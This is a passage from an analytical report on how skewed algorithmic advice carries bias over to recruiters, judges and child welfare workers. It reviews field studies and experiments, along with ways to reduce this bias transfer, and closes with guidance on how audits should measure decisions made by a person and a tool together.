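Jobindex would get the 0.70 by automatically contacting the recommender's top candidates. The weighted-advice model predicts that recruiters who used the list would score between 0.70 and the 0.81 of recruiters alone, but they reached 0.85. Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the recommender do better together than either does alone, and suggest that looking through the list improved the recruiters' later searches.

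### Which jobs the recruiters chose

Recruiters decided job by job whether to use the list, often based on the job's difficulty or industry. If they tended to use it for office jobs and skip it for building trades, the ratio would be higher with the list even if the list had no effect.

The recommender produced a list for every job, whether or not recruiters used it, so its lists give a rough idea of how the jobs differed. Among its top candidates, the ratio was 0.71 for the jobs where recruiters used the list and, given the overall figure of 0.70, must have been about 0.68 for the others. For the full lists of 100, the same calculation gives 0.66 and 0.61. So the recommender listed more women for the jobs where recruiters used the list, with ratios 0.03 to 0.05 higher.

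The advantage of the combination over recruiters alone is about the same size (0.854 − 0.813 = 0.041), so much or all of it could come from the choice of jobs. The paper's text gives this advantage as 0.063, but that is the difference between recruiters alone and the later searches.

There is better evidence that recruiters didn't take on the recommender's full skew. Even the candidates they chose from its list were more balanced than the top of the list, with a ratio of 0.79 against 0.71. They also relied on the list only in part, since roughly a quarter of the people they contacted must have come from it for the ratios of 0.79 and 0.88 to combine to 0.85.

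Jobindex hides candidates' names, photographs, dates of birth and gender in the search results so that recruiters don't consider them. Recruiters might still guess a candidate's gender from their career history, but the study can't show what happens when a woman's name triggers a stereotype. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants could see names that signalled race.

Hiding gender also makes one of the study's findings harder to explain. Among recruiters who skipped the list, the ratio rose from 0.69 for candidates they viewed in search results to 0.81 for those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers attribute the rise to extra scrutiny and suggest that recruiters may be aiming for diversity, which is hard to do without seeing candidates' gender. Perhaps the searches turned up many poorly matched men, whom recruiters dropped on a closer look.

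The ratio also varied widely between occupations. In nursing and midwifery, women made up 70.5% of the CVs, but recruiters contacted them at 0.87 times the rate of men. The ratio was 0.73 in childcare, 0.59 for electricians and 1.39 in executive management. Recruiters contacted women at a higher rate than men in only 13 of 87 categories. These figures combine jobs with and without the recommender's list, so they can't show where the recommender helped or harmed.

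### A baseline of recruiters who already know the tool

Over the 27 months, the ratio rose significantly for jobs where recruiters used the list. If the recruiters had gradually absorbed the recommender's preference for men, the ratio should have fallen. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters learned the recommender's strengths and weaknesses. But the ratio also rose for the recommender's top candidates, although nobody had retrained it, so the mix of people in the database had probably changed.

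Comparing jobs where recruiters used the list with jobs where they skipped it is also a poor test for carry-over, because a recruiter who skips the list for one job may have used it for dozens of others. If the lists had changed how recruiters search, the change would affect both sets of jobs, and the comparison would miss it. Records from before the recommender was introduced would make a better baseline. Kaya and Bogers had data on 33,569 jobs completed before April 2023, but used it only to decide how long the list should be.

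The Danish records also end when a recruiter contacts someone, because Jobindex doesn't find out who gets the job. An employer can follow applicants through to a job offer. In *After the algorithms*, Bursell and Roumbanis (2024) studied diversity in hiring at a large company with many sites and developed the concept of "meta-algorithmic judgment" to understand recruiting managers' role. The concept is useful because a manager who receives a ranking has to judge it as well as the applicants. But a change in who gets hired after a company adopts such a system combines the effects of the algorithm, the managers and any change in who applies. To find bias transfer, researchers would need to isolate the managers' choices.

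### Virginia: the same score, different sentences

Sentences in Virginia from before July 2002 provide a baseline, because that month the state introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences who had no record of violence. The score depends on age, sex, employment, marital status and criminal history, but not on race. For the quarter of offenders with the lowest scores, a ticked box on the cover sheet recommends an alternative to jail or prison, but judges are free to ignore the recommendation.

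Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared sentences before and after the change, using ineligible defendants as a comparison group. The recommendations influenced judges. Defendants who scored just low enough to be recommended for leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed the cutoff. But judges followed fewer than half of these recommendations.

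Judges treated defendants with the same risk score differently. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) compares defendants who also had the same judge and the same recommended sentence under the state's guidelines. Black defendants got sentences about 12% longer than others, and defendants under 23 got sentences about 23% shorter than older ones. According to a talk abstract on the Harvard Chan School's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021) page, judges were more likely to follow the recommendations for leniency when the defendant was White.

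This looks like selective adherence, but judges in Virginia already gave Black defendants harsher sentences before the score existed and may simply have continued to do so. Showing that the score made things worse would require evidence that the racial gap in sentences grew after 2002.

Across the state, the gap between Black and other defendants' sentences didn't detectably grow after the score was introduced. Black defendants' sentences lengthened by 0.6 months relative to other defendants', with a confidence interval from about −0.2 to 1.4 months. Black defendants' average sentence before the change was 10.6 months, so a moderate increase is still possible.

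The racial gap did grow in the courts where the recommendations had the most influence. Stevenson and Doleac give two reasons: Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more lenient towards White defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores. The weighted-advice model predicts the first of these effects. But these courts weren't randomly selected and may have differed from the rest in other ways.

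The tool most clearly influenced the sentencing of young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so youth raises the risk score, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency. If judges had followed every recommendation, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, but it rose by 4. Judges moved about a quarter of the way towards the tool's recommendations, somewhat less than the average weight of advice in laboratory studies. Whether the tool is skewed against young people depends on how much sentences should reflect blame as well as risk.

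Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time. Later, the state removed socioeconomic markers from the tool, and Stevenson and Doleac found no resulting change in racial disparities. Removing a suspect item from a score may have little effect when judges follow the score only some of the time.

### Kentucky: a recommendation as cover

Even before a new law in June 2011, judges in Kentucky saw a defendant's risk level (low, moderate or high) before they set bail. The level came from a points system (McKay, 2025, *Who decides?*). For example, a new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and having no verified means of support added 1. Before the law, judges let only 32% of low- and moderate-risk defendants go free without paying bail. The law recommended release without payment for all defendants at these two levels, and the risk calculation stayed the same.

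Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient decisions in these cases rose by about half. Some of the rise came from judges who hadn't been using the risk levels before. For cases near the line between moderate and high risk, Albright attributes a 30–40% rise to the recommendation itself.

The explanation is that judges can avoid blame by pointing to the recommendation if someone they release commits a crime. Tools can therefore protect people from blame, as some theories of bias transfer assume, though here the protection was for leniency rather than prejudice.

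Albright's slides report that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. As in Virginia, that could have happened without any influence from the recommendation. But a comparison over time points to a real change. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) summarises earlier work by Albright in which the racial gap in judges' decisions was larger after the law than before it, and larger than the gap in the recommendations alone.

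This resembles amplification, except that the advice was less skewed than the judges. Their response to it widened the gap, much as selective adherence would. But the gap could also have widened for more innocent reasons. Suppose judges had released 34% of white defendants and 28% of Black defendants without bail, and the law raised both rates by half, to 51% and 42%. The gap would grow from 6 points to 9. The gap could also widen if judges in mostly white counties followed the law more closely than other judges, even if every judge treated Black and white defendants alike.

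### Child welfare: did workers correct the tool?

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used an algorithm since August 2016 to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool gives each report a score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the family. A caseworker assesses the report and then runs the tool, and a supervisor makes the final decision. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and a supervisor who disagrees must document the reasons. Supervisors overrode the default for 21% of the children it covered.

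Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. The county later gave the researchers corrected data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The table gives the results of the repeated analysis, with the original gaps in the last column.

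| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap (points) | Original gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 | 11.3 |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 | 20 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 | 9 |

In both analyses, the gap when workers decided with the tool was less than half what it would have been with the tool alone. Cheng and colleagues also observed and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors, and concluded that workers reduced the gap by looking at each report as a whole and allowing for the tool's limitations. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a blog post about the study, gives the example of a worker who dismissed a prison sentence from ten years earlier as irrelevant to the family's current situation.

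Workers may well have done this, but the smaller gap doesn't show that they did. Deciding half the cases by coin toss and leaving the rest to the tool would also have cut the gap, from 17.9 points to about 9. Almost any disagreement with a skewed tool narrows the gap, unless the disagreement is skewed in the same direction.

The comparison with the tool alone is also open to dispute. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, call it "purely theoretical" because the county never intended the tool to decide alone. They argue that the relevant comparison is with what workers did before they had the tool. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped develop the tool, so they have an interest in the answer. But the argument is sound, because nobody in Allegheny would have let the algorithm replace the workers.

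Using records from 2010 to 2020, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that reports about Black children were 11 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation before the tool was introduced, and that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. It also cut the racial gap in removals from the home within three months by 1.7 points, nearly half. The figures from Stapleton and colleagues show a much smaller fall in the investigation gap, from 7.8 points to 7.1, which could easily be chance. Their data covered only about a year and a half before the tool, and their comparison didn't account for other trends.

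Most of the improvement that Rittenhouse and colleagues found was among high-scoring reports, where the default probably mattered most. A default to investigate gives workers less room to treat families with the same score differently. If workers had been dismissing high-risk reports about White children more readily than those about Black children, the default would have raised the investigation rate for White children and narrowed the gap, even though the tool gave Black children higher scores on average. This would explain how workers could follow a tool with a larger racial gap than their own and end up with a smaller gap.

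Some of the racial gap in scores may reflect real differences in risk, so it isn't necessarily a skew in the strict sense. But Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that, before the tool was introduced, Black children were 8.8 to 10.5 percentage points more likely to be investigated than White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. By this estimate, most of the workers' original gap was unjustified.

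The two teams also disagree about accuracy. Cheng and colleagues first found that the tool alone would have been 4.5 percentage points more accurate than workers using it. With the corrected data, the workers were ahead by 2 points, and the team withdrew any conclusion about which was more accurate. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that both false alarms and missed cases fell for children of both races after workers began using the tool. Neither team could observe what would have happened to a child if the worker had decided differently.

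A randomized trial avoids many of these difficulties. In *Better Together?* (2025), Rittenhouse and colleagues report a field experiment elsewhere in the United States that randomly selected the families for which workers could see a risk score. Access to the score reduced hospital stays for child injuries and narrowed racial gaps in contact with child protection, especially among low-risk children. Only 4% of the children involved with the agency were Black, so the racial result is based on few families. When workers could see the score, they also spent more of their discussions on matters it didn't cover, which suggests that it freed them to concentrate on other parts of the report.

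### Why the records look better than the experiments

Participants in the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues followed severely skewed advice most of the time, while the Danish recruiters and Allegheny's workers ended up with smaller gaps than their tools. These results differ partly because the studies made different comparisons. Wilson and colleagues compared people with and without advice, whereas the headline results from Denmark and Allegheny compare people's decisions with those the tool alone would have produced. By the second comparison, participants in the hiring experiment also corrected their tool, since they still chose about half of the qualified candidates that the severely skewed version rejected.

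The tools in use were also less extreme. The Danish recommender's top candidates had an impact ratio of 0.70, compared with zero for the severely skewed tool. Users of the deployed tools also had much more information than Wilson and colleagues' participants. Recruiters with thousands of CVs to search can easily find someone better than a recommended candidate, and a child welfare worker has details of the allegation that the tool doesn't use. Allegheny's caseworkers also assessed a report before running the tool, which may have weakened any anchoring on the score.

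Trained staff may be better at recognising bad advice. For more than a year, a technical fault gave some families in Allegheny the wrong scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, another study of child abuse hotline screening, found that workers who had done the job before the tool was introduced followed its scores less closely than newer colleagues did. It found no sign that this difference depended on the child's race. Training alone is unlikely to explain these findings, because clinicians in the crisis-hotline experiment were as easily influenced as the public. Experience of making the same decisions without a tool may matter more.

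The court records resemble the laboratory results more than the Danish recruitment records do. In Green and Chen's experiment, online workers gave more weight to risk scores that counted against Black defendants, and judges in Kentucky and Virginia were less likely to follow recommendations that favoured Black defendants. Judges see the defendant's race, while the Danish search results hide candidates' gender from recruiters. That could explain why judges' discretion widened gaps in some places and recruiters' discretion did not, but the decisions, countries and tools also differ.

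The records may also miss bias transfer that does occur. They cover trained people making decisions with real consequences, over years instead of minutes, but even Virginia's records lack a fully clean comparison. About 30% of apparently eligible defendants there never received a risk score, and someone had to decide which cases to leave out. As staff change, it also becomes harder to establish how people would decide if they had never used the tool. Once the people who worked before the tool have left, an agency can switch it off and measure how their successors decide, but those successors will have learned the job using it.

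## Tests of ways to reduce bias transfer

An employer whose screening tool favours men can change the scores or how recruiters use them. Changing how recruiters use them is usually cheaper, and it may be the only option if the employer bought the tool and can't alter it.

### Warnings that AI makes mistakes

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested warnings in three experiments, using the coloured-cell task from their earlier work on carry-over. The AI again always mislabelled one type of image, and participants worked first with the AI and then without it.

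In experiment 1, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, others read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The researchers used a general warning in experiments 2 and 3, which had 198 and 243 online participants. It said that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. Experiment 3 also included a group that read the warning but got no AI recommendations.

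The table gives error rates on the type of image that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants read | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 | General warning | 32% | 15% |
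| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | General warning, but no AI at any stage | 4% | 6% |

In experiment 1, the groups differed significantly only in the second half of the advised images, where students told about the 20% error rate made fewer errors than students told nothing. Vicente and Matute recommend stating a tool's error rate instead of its accuracy, but the two wordings didn't produce significantly different results. In experiment 2, the general warning reduced errors about as much after the AI was removed as before.

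In experiment 3, the warning made almost no difference while the AI was advising. Afterwards, warned participants had an error rate of 15%, more than twice the 6% among people who had never had the AI. This difference fell short of significance only because the test corrected for many other comparisons, and it would have been significant on its own (p ≈ 0.04). Unwarned participants did differ significantly from people who had never had the AI, so the researchers conclude that the warning reduced carry-over. But warned and unwarned participants didn't differ significantly from each other.

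A rough pooling of the published averages across the experiments, comparing the 20% message or the general warning with no warning, gives a reduction of 11 percentage points during the advice (margin of error about 6 points) and 12 after it (about 5 points). Warnings therefore probably help at both stages, and the weak result during the advice in experiment 3 may be partly chance. The warnings don't remove the effect, though, and there was no sign that they stopped people from extending the AI's bias to ambiguous images.

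Warned participants didn't reject correct advice more often. In experiment 3, on images with a slight majority of light cells, where the AI was right, warned participants made errors 5% of the time, compared with 13% for people without the AI. However, the task was easy enough that people who ignored the AI could usually see the answer themselves, so distrust led to few errors. It could lead to more in a task where people need the help. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which an explicit warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model.

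### Telling people which way a tool leans

A recruiter can't tell from a general warning which recommendations to doubt. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested a more specific warning in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*. In their experiment, 350 people in the United States judged whether loan applicants would repay on time, with advice from a model deliberately trained to favour men. In each of two rounds, the model predicted on-time repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women. Between rounds, the researchers told participants about this gap and explained that it broke the American rule of thumb for impact ratios.

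This disclosure alone did not significantly affect decisions or how fair people thought the model was. One participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

Some participants also saw a chart of how much each fact about an applicant had contributed to the prediction. Without disclosure of the bias, the charts made decisions less fair, because participants accepted fewer women. This happened even when the chart showed gender counting against women and participants recognised that as unfair. Disclosing the bias to people who had the charts raised women's acceptance rate again, but their decisions were no fairer than those of people who got neither the chart nor the disclosure.

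In one version of the experiment, disclosure combined with charts reduced accuracy by about 1%. Part of that drop resulted from the study's design, because the researchers had assigned genders so that women in the data repaid on time less often. The experiment had no group without AI, so it shows how people's response to skewed advice changed but not how much bias transferred to them.

Explanations might also strengthen carry-over. Goyal and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues in which explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after they lost access to the model.

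### What an explanation highlights

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022), 600 online participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each person was a professor or a teacher. The AI made six errors, all of which fitted gender stereotypes. It classified three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors. All three groups of participants saw the same AI recommendations. One group saw only these, the second also saw highlights on words related to the job, such as "faculty", and the third saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "husband".

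Neither kind of highlighting made people more accurate. Every group was right between 57% and 59% of the time, about as often as the AI.

The highlighting did change whom people misjudged. Without it, participants mistook 41% of the female professors for teachers and 22% of the male ones, a gap of 19 percentage points. Highlighting gendered words cut the gap to about 10 points, and highlighting job-related words widened it. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the highlighted words were about gender. They overrode correct recommendations as well as wrong ones, so the gap shrank partly because they mistook more male professors for teachers.

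Error rates became more equal, which is an improvement if that was the aim. But people didn't get better at finding the AI's mistakes, and finding mistakes is the usual reason for having a person check its output.

Participants also rated the AI as fairer when the highlighted words were job-related, even though its recommendations were the same. A supplier could therefore make a biased tool more persuasive by highlighting only job-related words.

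### A display of bias beside balanced advice

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) had 48 Americans without relevant expertise decide whether to grant parole to people whose profiles came from real criminal records. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with AI recommendations, and some with both recommendations and a chart showing how biased the AI was for or against an ethnic group. Participants treated different groups most unequally when they decided alone and least unequally when they had the chart.

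But the advice in this experiment had no skew, so it couldn't test whether people can resist skewed advice. The researchers balanced the recommendations by race, sex and whether the person had reoffended, so the AI favoured no group and was right exactly half the time. They simulated the bias in the charts with random numbers. At most, the experiment could show that displaying bias makes people's own judgements more even-handed.

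Even that is doubtful, because participants made different numbers of decisions in each condition. The table compares the reported accuracy gaps with the average gap that chance alone would produce for an unbiased person who is right 60% of the time.

| Condition | Decisions per person | Gap by race (points) | Gap by sex (points) | Gap expected by chance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 27 | 24 | 27 |
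| Balanced advice | 16 | 17 | 17 | 19 |
| Balanced advice and bias chart | 32 | 11 | 11 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues measured the size of each person's gap and ignored its direction, so chance differences couldn't cancel out across participants. These differences are much larger with four decisions per group than with sixteen. None of the reported gaps is larger than chance would produce, and the whole improvement could come from the difference in the number of decisions. The researchers say that a simulation before the study had ruled this problem out, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures. Giving every condition the same number of decisions would settle the question.

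Overall accuracy stayed at about 60%. The paper reports that decisions to deny parole were right 63% of the time with the chart and 45% without AI. But half of the candidates had reoffended, so if 60% of all decisions were right, more than half of the denials must have been right. The 45% may come from averaging over participants, some of whom denied parole to hardly anyone.

Participants rated the system's usability lower with the chart (65 out of 100) than with the recommendations alone (73). They agreed with the AI about as often in both conditions.

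### Deciding before the advice appears

If people anchor on advice, it should influence them less when they see it after the case. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports a test of this with general anchors, not AI advice. Participants' estimates covered an average of 51% of the distance from the anchor to the true value when they saw the anchor before the background information. This rose to 68% when they saw it afterwards, which means the later anchor had less influence but still a good deal.

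A stricter procedure has people commit to an answer before they see any advice. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* did this and still moved about halfway to the AI's estimate on average, more than the 37% average in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis. The AI's influence appeared stronger under time pressure.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice also doesn't prevent its bias from carrying over, since Glickman and Sharot's participants did so on every case and still picked up the bias. The tool also saves a recruiter little time if they must judge every application before opening it.

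### Hiding group membership

An employer can hide applicants' gender from the recruiter, as the Danish job portal does. This should limit selective adherence, because recruiters can't treat advice about women differently if they don't know which applicants are women. But the tool's skew can still affect their decisions, and they have less chance to correct it. The participants in Germany who partly corrected a biased algorithm's scores for Turkish applicants could hardly have done so without seeing the names.

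Hiding gender from the tool can fail in a different way, because other facts can reveal it. In one version of the loan experiment, the model was given applicants' universities but not their gender, and it still disadvantaged women by marking down applicants from women's colleges. Some participants who saw the charts came to think less of those colleges too. One wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college". The bias against women looked like an opinion about universities, and the charts alone didn't help participants notice the unfairness.

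Telling these participants both about the bias and which universities were women's colleges helped them notice the bias. Their decisions became fairer only if they also had the charts, and some had trouble remembering which universities were women's colleges.

Schoeffer and colleagues point to research showing that removing gender or race from a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for fair results, and that including it sometimes leaves disadvantaged groups better off. The mathematics experiment by Gillis and colleagues is an example of such a benefit.

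### Describing a case instead of recommending an action

In the crisis-hotline experiment, flags protected people from a biased model but made a sound model less useful. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* tested a more elaborate alternative with 290 people in Britain, who judged whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some got a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Others got no recommendation but could explore the evidence and its uncertainties.

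Recommendations lowered the amount of evidence people needed before saying yes, and recommendations with an explanation lowered it most. People who knew more about the task were just as susceptible. People who saw only the evidence didn't differ significantly from people without AI. But their estimated shift was about half as large as the shift with a plain recommendation, and the difference between those two shifts could be due to chance.

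Examining the evidence didn't make people more accurate, and it took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for a plain recommendation. The difference adds up to more than an hour over 200 decisions.

The puzzles involved no demographic groups. In a task such as deciding whether to call the police, a lower threshold for saying yes could most harm the group that the tool flags more often.

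### Correcting the user or the system

Warnings mainly reduce the weight people give to advice, whereas correcting the system removes the skew from the advice itself. The two approaches have quite different effects in the weighted-advice model. Suppose again that the recruiter's own gap is 4 points in favour of men, and that a warning halves the weight on the tool from 30% to 15%. The table gives the gap in the recruiter's advised decisions.

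| | Tool favours men by 20 points | Tool treats men and women alike |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 8.8 points | 2.8 points |
| Warning | 6.4 points | 3.4 points |

Correcting the tool narrows the gap more than the warning does. It can also bring the gap below the recruiter's own 4 points, which ignoring a skewed tool can't do. With a fair tool, the warning widens the gap slightly because the recruiter relies less on advice that would have reduced their bias. An employer that corrects its tool should therefore remove the old warning.

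If recruiters learn from the advice, it matters when the tool is corrected. In the earlier learning example, the recruiter's own gap had grown to 10.6 points after five weeks. Correcting the tool then would leave a gap of 0.7 × 10.6 = 7.4 points, most of it from the recruiter's own judgement. Removing that part might require further training or a period of better advice. A bias test before screening, which Wilson and colleagues tried, also targets the recruiter's own views, but the evidence that it works is weak.

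An even-handed tool doesn't fully solve the problem either. People may follow its advice selectively, or they may benefit less from it when judging one group, as primary-care doctors did in the skin-disease experiment. Advice can also overcorrect. In Allan and colleagues' study, neutral advice reduced people's bias, but advice that challenged stereotypes reversed it.

Correcting a system for bias can also make it less accurate. The European Commission's fair AI was 6 percentage points less accurate in hiring than its generic one. An employer might reasonably accept that loss to avoid discriminating. If the accuracy comes from reproducing biased past decisions, there may be no real loss.

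People may also reject the corrected advice, as they seem to have done in the German experiment where recommending applicants of foreign background backfired.

Goyal and colleagues also note that users often have only limited access to the model, and that attempts to remove its bias may succeed only superficially. An employer in that position could disclose the bias instead, but people would probably trust the tool less. When the loan model's bias operated through universities, full disclosure together with the charts lowered participants' trust in it. Lower trust is reasonable when a model is biased, but it would be a drawback if the warning were out of date or wrong.

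## What fairness audits of decision support should measure

An employer must measure a tool's skew before correcting it or telling recruiters which way the tool leans. Most fairness audits measure it from the tool's output alone. An auditor collects past applications and compares how often the tool recommended applicants from different groups. Audits of language models, including the matched-pair tests described earlier, also leave out the user. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to agree or disagree with mirrored claims about, for instance, male and female managers, and offers the method to organisations choosing a model for hiring.

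### The four-fifths rule

An output audit usually reports an impact ratio, which American auditors usually compare with 0.8. According to *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), federal agencies have generally treated a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" isn't the legal test for discrimination, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law, calls it "merely a rule of thumb". Its federal backing may be weakening. According to a June 2026 federal memo reported in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026), acting against unequal outcomes without proof of intent contradicts the main employment discrimination law. Kaya and Bogers note that the rule may not apply in the EU.

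A ratio is also a poor measure of how many people a gap affects. If a tool recommends 2% of men and 1% of women, the ratio is 0.50 and the gap is one percentage point. If it recommends 95% of men and 80% of women, the ratio is 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule, but the gap is 15 points and women are four times as likely as men not to be recommended. An audit should therefore report both the ratio and the gap in percentage points.

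### Two tools and their recruiters

Even a well-measured ratio for the tool can be a poor guide to the decisions people make with it. In the invented example below, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to each of two employers, and all are equally qualified. The percentages are the shares of recommended and non-recommended applicants whom the recruiters choose.

| | Tool A: men | Tool A: women | Tool B: men | Tool B: women |
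|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended by the tool | 400 | 340 | 400 | 280 |
| Recommended and chosen | 360 (90%) | 272 (80%) | 360 (90%) | 252 (90%) |
| Not recommended but chosen | 60 (10%) | 33 (5%) | 30 (5%) | 108 (15%) |
| Total chosen | 420 | 305 | 390 | 360 |

Tool A's recommendations have an impact ratio of 340 / 400 = 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. But its recruiters accept a larger share of the recommended men than of the recommended women, and they overrule the tool's rejections more often for men. The ratio for the people they choose is 305 / 420 = 0.73, which fails. If they had responded to the tool's advice on women as they did to its advice on men, they would have chosen 372 women and the ratio would have been 0.89.

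Tool B fails with a ratio of 0.70. Recruiters who use it accept recommended men and women equally often and also select many more women it did not recommend, so the ratio after their decisions is 360 / 390 = 0.92. An auditor who looked only at the tools' recommendations would approve the tool that leads to less equal final decisions.

Tool B could still do harm. Of the candidates its recruiters choose, 30% of the women and 8% of the men come from outside the tool's recommendations. If a new manager tells the recruiters to stick to the list, or they become too busy to search beyond it, the ratio will fall back towards 0.70. Auditors should therefore examine the tool as well as the decisions.

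The totals also can't show whether either tool changed anything, because that depends on how the recruiters decide alone.

### An audit of person and tool together

A joint audit is easiest before an employer introduces a tool, because the recruiters have not yet learned anything from it. They first work without the tool for a few weeks. The employer then gives it to a randomly chosen half of them while the others continue without it. Finally, the employer withdraws the tool, so all the recruiters work without it again.

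The employer should randomise recruiters rather than applications. If each recruiter saw advice on only some applications, what they learned from it could affect their unaided decisions, which would then no longer be a clean baseline. The Dane County bail trial, which randomised cases before a single judge, could measure the immediate effect of advice but might have missed any carry-over into the cases decided without it.

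Suppose the tool's recommendations favour men by 20 points, and the recruiters' decisions favour men by these amounts:

| Stage | Recruiters given the tool (points) | Recruiters never given it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 4 | 4 |
| While half have it | 12 | 5 |
| After its withdrawal | 9 | 5 |

The gap grew by 8 points among recruiters with the tool, but also by 1 point among those without it, perhaps because the mix of vacancies changed. The bias transfer is therefore 8 − 1 = 7 points. The same method gives a carry-over of (9 − 4) − (5 − 4) = 4 points. Since nobody knows how long carry-over lasts outside the laboratory, the employer should keep measuring for at least a month or two after withdrawing the tool.

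The propagation ratio is 12 / 20 = 0.6, but it doesn't subtract the recruiters' unaided gap of 5. A better estimate of the tool's influence is how far the recruiters moved from their unaided gap toward the tool's gap, as a share of the distance between the two, which is (12 − 5) / (20 − 5) = 47%. This estimate is unstable when the two gaps are close together, so it is most useful for tools with a large skew.

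The audit should also report overrides separately for men and women, including how often recruiters reject candidates the tool recommends and how often they choose candidates it doesn't. In the example with tool A, recruiters rejected 10% of the recommended men and 20% of the recommended women. This difference could be selective adherence, or the recruiters might have made the same choices without the tool.

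To tell the difference, the employer can run the tool for the recruiters who work alone and store its recommendations without showing them. Suppose those recruiters choose 60% of the men the tool would have recommended and 20% of the women, while recruiters who see the advice choose 90% of the recommended men and 80% of the recommended women. For both sexes, seeing the advice leads recruiters to accept three quarters of the recommended candidates they would otherwise have rejected. They give the advice equal weight for men and women, and the difference in override rates (10% for men and 20% for women) comes from their own bias.

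The Danish records that Kaya and Bogers analysed amount to only a partial joint audit, because there was no random assignment and every recruiter had used the recommender.

An employer already using a tool can't recover a clean baseline, but it can withdraw the tool from a random half of its recruiters and compare the gap between groups of applicants in each half's decisions. Any immediate difference between the halves is the effect of seeing advice. If the difference then grows, the recruiters without the tool may be unlearning what they learned from it. The employer can also compare new recruiters if it randomly chooses which of them start with the tool.

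### How many decisions an audit needs

Suppose recruiters choose about 30% of applicants. By the usual standards, an audit should have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of men, and of women, that it needs is then

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / d²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two selection rates, d is the gap between them, and 7.85 follows from the two standards. For a 5-point gap, with rates of 32.5% and 27.5%, this gives 7.85 × 0.419 / 0.0025, or about 1,315 men and 1,315 women.

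That is enough to show that recruiters with the tool treat men and women differently. Showing that the tool changed the gap by 5 points takes four times as many decisions, because the auditor has to estimate the gap both with and without the tool, and each estimate has its own error.

| What the audit should detect | Decisions needed |
|---|---|
| A 5-point gap among recruiters with the tool | 2,600 |
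| A 10-point difference in the gap with and without the tool | 2,600 |
| A 5-point difference | 10,500 |
| A 2.5-point difference | 42,000 |

The last row matters for carry-over. If a tool widens the gap by 5 points and half of that increase remains after the tool is withdrawn, an audit large enough to detect the transfer will probably miss the carry-over.

These figures are minimums because some recruiters are more biased than others. If each recruiter judges 50 men and 50 women, and recruiters' true gaps have a standard deviation of 5 points, the audit needs about 30% more decisions. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it needs more than twice the minimum. Adding recruiters helps more than adding decisions from the same ones.

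Using prepared applications can reduce the sample an audit needs. Two recruiters judge the same application, one under a man's name and the other under a woman's, as in a matched-pair audit of a model. If the two recruiters reach different decisions on a fifth of the pairs, about 620 pairs are enough to detect a 5-point gap. But recruiters may guess that the applications aren't real, and prepared applications leave out much of what makes real ones hard to compare.

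### New York City's Local Law 144

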